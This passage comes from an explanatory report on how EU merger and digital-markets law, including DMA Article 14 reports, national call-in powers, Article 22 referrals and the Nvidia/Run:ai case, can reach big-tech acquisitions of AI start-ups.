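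OpenAI is closer to gatekeeper status. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, as it announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. That law deals with illegal content and with risks to users and society. Designation under it does not make a company a gatekeeper or oblige it to report acquisitions.

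ChatGPT's designation under the DSA makes a DMA designation easier to imagine. Generative AI is not a core platform service under the DMA, but search engines are, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) pointed out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They put the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million, more than three times the DMA's threshold of 45 million. They think a gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched", although the DMA's test would be harder to meet than the DSA's.

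One obstacle to designating OpenAI is that a service must meet the DMA's user thresholds for three years in a row, and OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as a search engine only since 2024. But the European Commission can also designate a company that misses the thresholds if a market investigation finds that its service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers. It opened two such investigations in November 2025, into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. It has also said that it is monitoring whether certain AI services should be designated as virtual assistants, a category the DMA already covers and one that might suit a chatbot better than "search engine".

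Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers and must report their concentrations throughout the digital sector, so a cloud designation would not change their duties under Article 14. A first designation would require OpenAI to report every concentration it planned in the digital sector. Even if the designation covered only ChatGPT's search function, OpenAI would have to report purchases unrelated to search.

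## What can authorities do with a report?

Suppose the gatekeeper in the earlier example has reported its €2 billion purchase of an AI start-up, a deal below the EU turnover thresholds, and the Commission has forwarded the report to the member states. A merger review can then begin in three ways. The deal may meet a country's ordinary thresholds, a national authority may demand a review even if it doesn't, or a country may refer the deal to the Commission. If none of these happens, an authority may still be able to challenge the completed purchase as an abuse of a dominant position.

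### Review under national thresholds

The gatekeeper has to work out for itself which national thresholds the deal meets, and normally has to file before completing it. The €2 billion price is well above Germany's €400 million threshold, so a filing there would depend on whether the start-up has substantial operations in the country. Portugal and Spain also have thresholds based on market share, which a small company can meet if it leads a narrow market. According to *Catch Me If You Can Part II*, an overview of recent cases by the law firm Weil, these thresholds leave more room for interpretation because they depend on how the market is defined. For example, a start-up with a tiny share of all AI software might have most of the sales of AI tools for reading X-rays.

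An Article 14 report gives the deal's price and the countries concerned, which helps a national authority check the gatekeeper's conclusions. If the deal does meet the thresholds, the authority can clear it, attach conditions or prohibit it under its own law.

Germany's competition authority can also order a company to notify mergers that fall below the German thresholds. Weil reported that the authority issued the first such order in November 2025, requiring the waste company Remondis to notify all its future mergers in waste management. A similar order covering a gatekeeper's AI acquisitions would let the authority review each deal, whereas Article 14 only gives it information.

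### Call-in powers

A call-in power lets a national authority demand a notification for a deal that falls below its ordinary thresholds. The most authoritative list of countries with this power comes from the European Competition Network's *Joint Statement on the Implementation of Merger Call-in Mechanisms* (2026). The network brings together the Commission and the national competition authorities. As of 23 June 2026, the position was as follows:

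- **EU states with the power:** Bulgaria, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden.
- **Other European states with the power:** Iceland and Norway.
- **EU states considering it:** Belgium, Cyprus, Czechia, Finland, France, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania and Slovakia.

If all twelve go ahead, 21 of the 27 member states will have call-in powers. Until 2021, only Sweden, Lithuania and Norway had them, according to Financier Worldwide's *Merger control and the rise of national call-in powers in the EU*.

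Each country sets its own conditions. In Italy, the authority must see concrete risks to competition, and the deal must either meet one of two national turnover thresholds or involve companies with combined worldwide turnover of at least €5 billion, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia/Run:AI referral*. Any gatekeeper of the size in the example would meet the €5 billion threshold by itself. The Italian authority can act until six months after the deal closes. Once it does, the companies have 30 days to notify or face fines, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Refers to the Commission the Nvidia/Run:ai Acquisition*.

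Six months is long enough for an authority that receives the report promptly, but it leaves little time for anyone who relies on the public register. If a gatekeeper completes a deal the day after reporting it, a competitor who first learns of the deal from the register has at most two months to persuade the Italian authority to act.

Authorities have blocked deals after calling them in. According to the European Competition Network, Lithuania blocked a deal in online ticket distribution in 2021, and Iceland blocked one in medical imaging the same year. Italy cleared a cement and concrete deal in 2024 only after the companies accepted remedies.

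But such cases are rare. Sweden and Lithuania have had the power to call in mergers for more than twenty years, yet Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Predictably Uncertain* (2025) counted only seven Swedish call-ins, and Financier Worldwide counted five in Lithuania. Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition authority, said that nearly every EU country with the power, apart from Italy, had called in only one merger (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*), but the Swedish and Lithuanian counts show that he was exaggerating.

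Denmark called in its first two deals in August 2025, including Uber's completed purchase of the parent company of the taxi firm Dantaxi. In March 2026, Ireland called in Uniphar's purchase of a software company. Neither Uber nor Uniphar is a gatekeeper, so authorities did not learn of these deals through Article 14.

### Referral to the Commission

A country that can review the deal may prefer to refer it to the Commission under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, especially if the start-up's customers are spread across Europe. Since the Illumina judgment, a country with its own merger control system can do this only if it has jurisdiction over the deal under that system. A call-in power may give it that jurisdiction, although Nvidia is contesting this in court.

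A country has 15 working days to make its request. Other countries then have another 15 to join, and the Commission has a further ten to decide whether to take the case. If the companies have not completed the deal when the Commission tells them about the request, they must wait until it rejects the request or clears the deal. If the Commission accepts the request, it has the same powers as in any other EU merger review, including the power to prohibit the deal.

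It is unclear when the first 15 days begin for a deal reported under Article 14, because the Merger Regulation does not specify whether a four-page report without market shares is enough to make the deal "known" to a country. A call-in makes the starting date clearer because it produces a formal notification.

Luxembourg is an exception to the rule on jurisdiction because it is the only member state without merger control. In July 2025 the EU's General Court confirmed in *Brasserie Nationale* that the Commission may accept referrals from such a country. The companies have appealed, but for now Luxembourg can in principle refer any deal that threatens to significantly affect competition on its territory, including one between two American AI companies. However, Weil noted that Luxembourg has shown no willingness to refer deals without a clear local connection, and that it plans to introduce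 merger control with a call-in power.

Member states can still refer a completed deal to the Commission, though not indefinitely. In 2026 Portugal, later joined by Spain and Italy, asked the Commission to examine Vanderlande's €300 million purchase of Siemens Logistics. The Commission refused because the companies had implemented the deal more than a year earlier. The guidance it withdrew after the Illumina judgment had usually limited referrals to six months after closing, if the closing was public. The Commission still seems to follow roughly that approach.

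### Nvidia and Run:ai

The best example of a call-in leading to a referral is Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software helps customers manage the computing power they use for AI. Run:ai's revenues were negligible, according to a Commission press release republished by EU Reporter, and the deal met neither the EU thresholds nor Italy's ordinary ones. The Italian authority called in the deal in September 2024 and then asked the Commission to take over.

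The Commission accepted Italy's request on 31 October, less than two months after losing the Illumina case, and so gained the power to stop the deal. Nvidia notified the deal on 15 November, and the Commission cleared it in December without conditions or an in-depth investigation. The campaign group ARTICLE 19, which had asked for such an investigation, criticised the decision in *European Commission: Refusal to probe AI merger threatens fair competition*, arguing that Nvidia would use Run:ai's software to strengthen its dominant position in AI chips.

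Nvidia is not a gatekeeper, so the deal did not come to light through Article 14. But Italy could use the same procedure for a deal that a gatekeeper reported.

Nvidia challenged that procedure in January 2025, when it asked the General Court to annul the Commission's decision to accept the referral. Its main argument, summarised in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Nvidia v Commission* (2025), is that the Commission broke the rule in Illumina by relying on Italy's "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". Nvidia also argues that Italy made its request too late.

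The first argument has some force, because the Court of Justice insisted in Illumina that companies must be able to predict whether they need a review. But Illumina concerned countries that could not review the deal under their own laws, whereas the Italian parliament had given its authority the power to review this one. If Nvidia's real objection is to the breadth of that power, an Italian court might seem the better place to raise it. Boyce (2026) reported in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in* that the judges asked at the March 2026 hearing why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in in the national courts.

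The General Court had not ruled by mid-June 2026 and does not appear to have done so since. The outcome will not affect Nvidia's ownership of Run:ai, because the Commission cleared that acquisition, but it matters a lot for later deals. According to Weil, the Commission had not accepted another referral based on a call-in power by June 2026. If Nvidia wins, countries could still call in deals and review them nationally. Gray told a conference that this would be a "huge headache", with several authorities reviewing the same deal at different times.

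No authority is publicly known to have reviewed an AI deal because of an Article 14 report. Carugati (2025), in *Submission to the Commission Public Consultation on the Digital Markets Act Review*, found that reporting worked well but that no case had been referred under the Merger Regulation. In April 2026, the European Commission said that member states could use the reports to decide on a national review or a referral, but it gave no example of either. Some authorities may have read a report, asked a few questions and decided that the deal was harmless, which would leave no public trace.

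### An abuse-of-dominance case after the deal

If every merger deadline has passed, an authority can turn to the rules against abuse of a dominant position. In March 2023, the Court of Justice held in *Towercast* that a national authority may examine a completed merger under those rules if the deal met no merger thresholds and no country had referred it to the Commission. The case concerned a French broadcasting company that had bought a competitor.

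The authority has to prove more than it would in a merger review. It must show that the buyer already dominates the target's market and that the purchase substantially impedes competition there, not merely that it strengthens the buyer. The test might be met if Google bought a promising rival in online search. It would be much harder to meet for Google's deal with Windsurf, because an authority would first have to show that Google dominated the market for AI coding tools. *Towercast* is therefore of little use when gatekeepers buy AI start-ups to enter a market, as they often do.

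An Article 14 report is also less useful in abuse cases, because the DMA's permission to use reports under merger law does not cover them. An authority could learn of the deal from the public register but would have to gather its own evidence.

The sanctions can include fines and orders to change conduct or, in serious cases, the structure of the business. The only fine so far for a merger of this kind came in November 2025, when the French authority fined Doctolib, an online medical booking company, €50,000 for buying its rival MonDocteur in 2018. It kept the fine low because the law had been uncertain before *Towercast*, so later cases could bring higher fines. But the fine came seven years after the purchase. AI changes a great deal in that time, and a fine so late would do little for a start-up's former customers.

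Authorities have occasionally moved faster. In January 2025 the Belgian authority used the separate rules on anticompetitive agreements to challenge a flour-industry acquisition before it was completed, and the companies abandoned it. The Netherlands changed its law in September 2025 to let its authority apply the abuse rules to mergers. The European Commission opened a case in 2024 into an acquisition by the animal-health company Zoetis, but Weil found no further announcement by June 2026. None of these cases concerned AI.

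### The DMA's temporary ban on acquisitions

The DMA itself gives the Commission one power over acquisitions. Under Article 18, the Commission can temporarily ban acquisitions by gatekeepers that systematically break the rules of conduct, which cover matters such as combining users' data and favouring the gatekeeper's own services.

The Commission needs three non-compliance decisions before it can ban a company from making acquisitions. It must also conduct a market investigation, which it should finish within 12 months, and show that the company has maintained, strengthened or extended its position as a gatekeeper. The ban must be proportionate and necessary to restore fairness and contestability, and it can cover only acquisitions involving the digital or data-collecting services that the breaches affected.

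No gatekeeper was close to this in April 2026. By then, the European Commission had issued two non-compliance decisions, one against Apple and one against Meta, according to its *Report on the Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Four more investigations were under way.

Under Article 18, the Commission would look at how the gatekeeper had behaved over several years, rather than at what a particular deal would do to competition, as an authority does in a merger review. It could therefore ban even harmless purchases by a company with a bad record, but it could not use Article 18 to stop a harmful purchase if the company's record was clean. Reports under Article 14 would help the Commission decide which kinds of acquisition a ban should cover and check that the gatekeeper was obeying it.

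### Should a report lead to more?

In its April 2026 review, the European Commission left the reporting template unchanged and called the information from Article 14 "very valuable". It also rejected calls from a "sizeable group of stakeholders" to amend the DMA more generally. The next review is due in 2029.

Çavuş found that only one of 25 big-tech acquisitions in 2025 went to the Commission for merger approval. The main objection is that the Commission can describe the other 24 in detail and still have no power to review them, which a longer template would not change.

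Carugati, a competition consultant who interviewed two national authorities and a gatekeeper for his submission to the review, was more cautious. He recommended that the Commission find out why no reported deal had been referred before changing its merger policy. This is sensible because the right reform depends on the reason. If national authorities examined the deals and found them harmless, the system may need no new powers. If they wanted to act but lacked jurisdiction, more countries need call-in powers or the EU needs different thresholds. If the reports arrived too late, the best remedy would be a minimum period between reporting a deal and completing it. That would require amending the DMA, which the Commission has ruled out for now.

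The European Competition Network regards call-in powers as consistent with Article 14, which it reads as a way to identify deals below the thresholds. Its members hold or would gain these powers, so their support is not surprising. But the network recommended that an authority call in only deals that fall below all its other thresholds and appear capable of materially harming competition on its territory, and in principle only within a fixed period. Countries could also require a local connection and let companies ask in advance whether a deal is likely to be reviewed. The network left open the alternative of new thresholds based on price or market share.

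Many competition lawyers dislike call-in powers because they make it harder to know whether a deal is safe from review. Kluwer Competition Law Blog pointed out that authorities had called in deals in wood processing, building maintenance and classified advertising, not just the technology and pharmaceutical deals usually cited to justify the power. It also inferred from the Run:ai case that a country might be able to call in the sale of a target with no revenue or activity there. This uncertainty is a modest problem for a gatekeeper, which has good lawyers and must report the deal anyway, but a bigger one for a start-up that is running out of money and needs the sale to close.

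Gray took the opposite view of the burden on business. Ireland received about 100 merger notifications in 2025, many for deals with very little effect on competition. He expected higher thresholds, due on 1 July 2026, to remove about half of these, with the call-in power as a safeguard for the few small deals that matter. By his account, call-in powers reduce paperwork overall but leave a small number of companies with less certainty.

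National powers are still an awkward way to review a purchase that affects the whole of Europe, particularly if Nvidia wins its case. An EU threshold based on price, or a call-in power for the Commission, would put such deals before a single authority. EU legislators would have to amend the Merger Regulation to create either. A call-in power limited to deals reported under Article 14 would be the narrower change and would add little paperwork for gatekeepers unless the Commission used it, but it would not cover purchases by Nvidia or OpenAI.

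The Commission is also revising its merger guidelines and had published a draft by June 2026. *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Slaughter and May, described the draft as a recalibration that gives more weight to a merger's benefits. These guidelines explain how the Commission assesses deals it already has the power to review. They cannot make an acqui-hire a concentration, because that depends on the definition in the Merger Regulation, which the Commission interprets in a separate notice on jurisdiction. If an acqui-hire did come under review, the gatekeeper might benefit from the new approach by arguing that a struggling start-up's engineers will achieve more with the gatekeeper's computing power and money.
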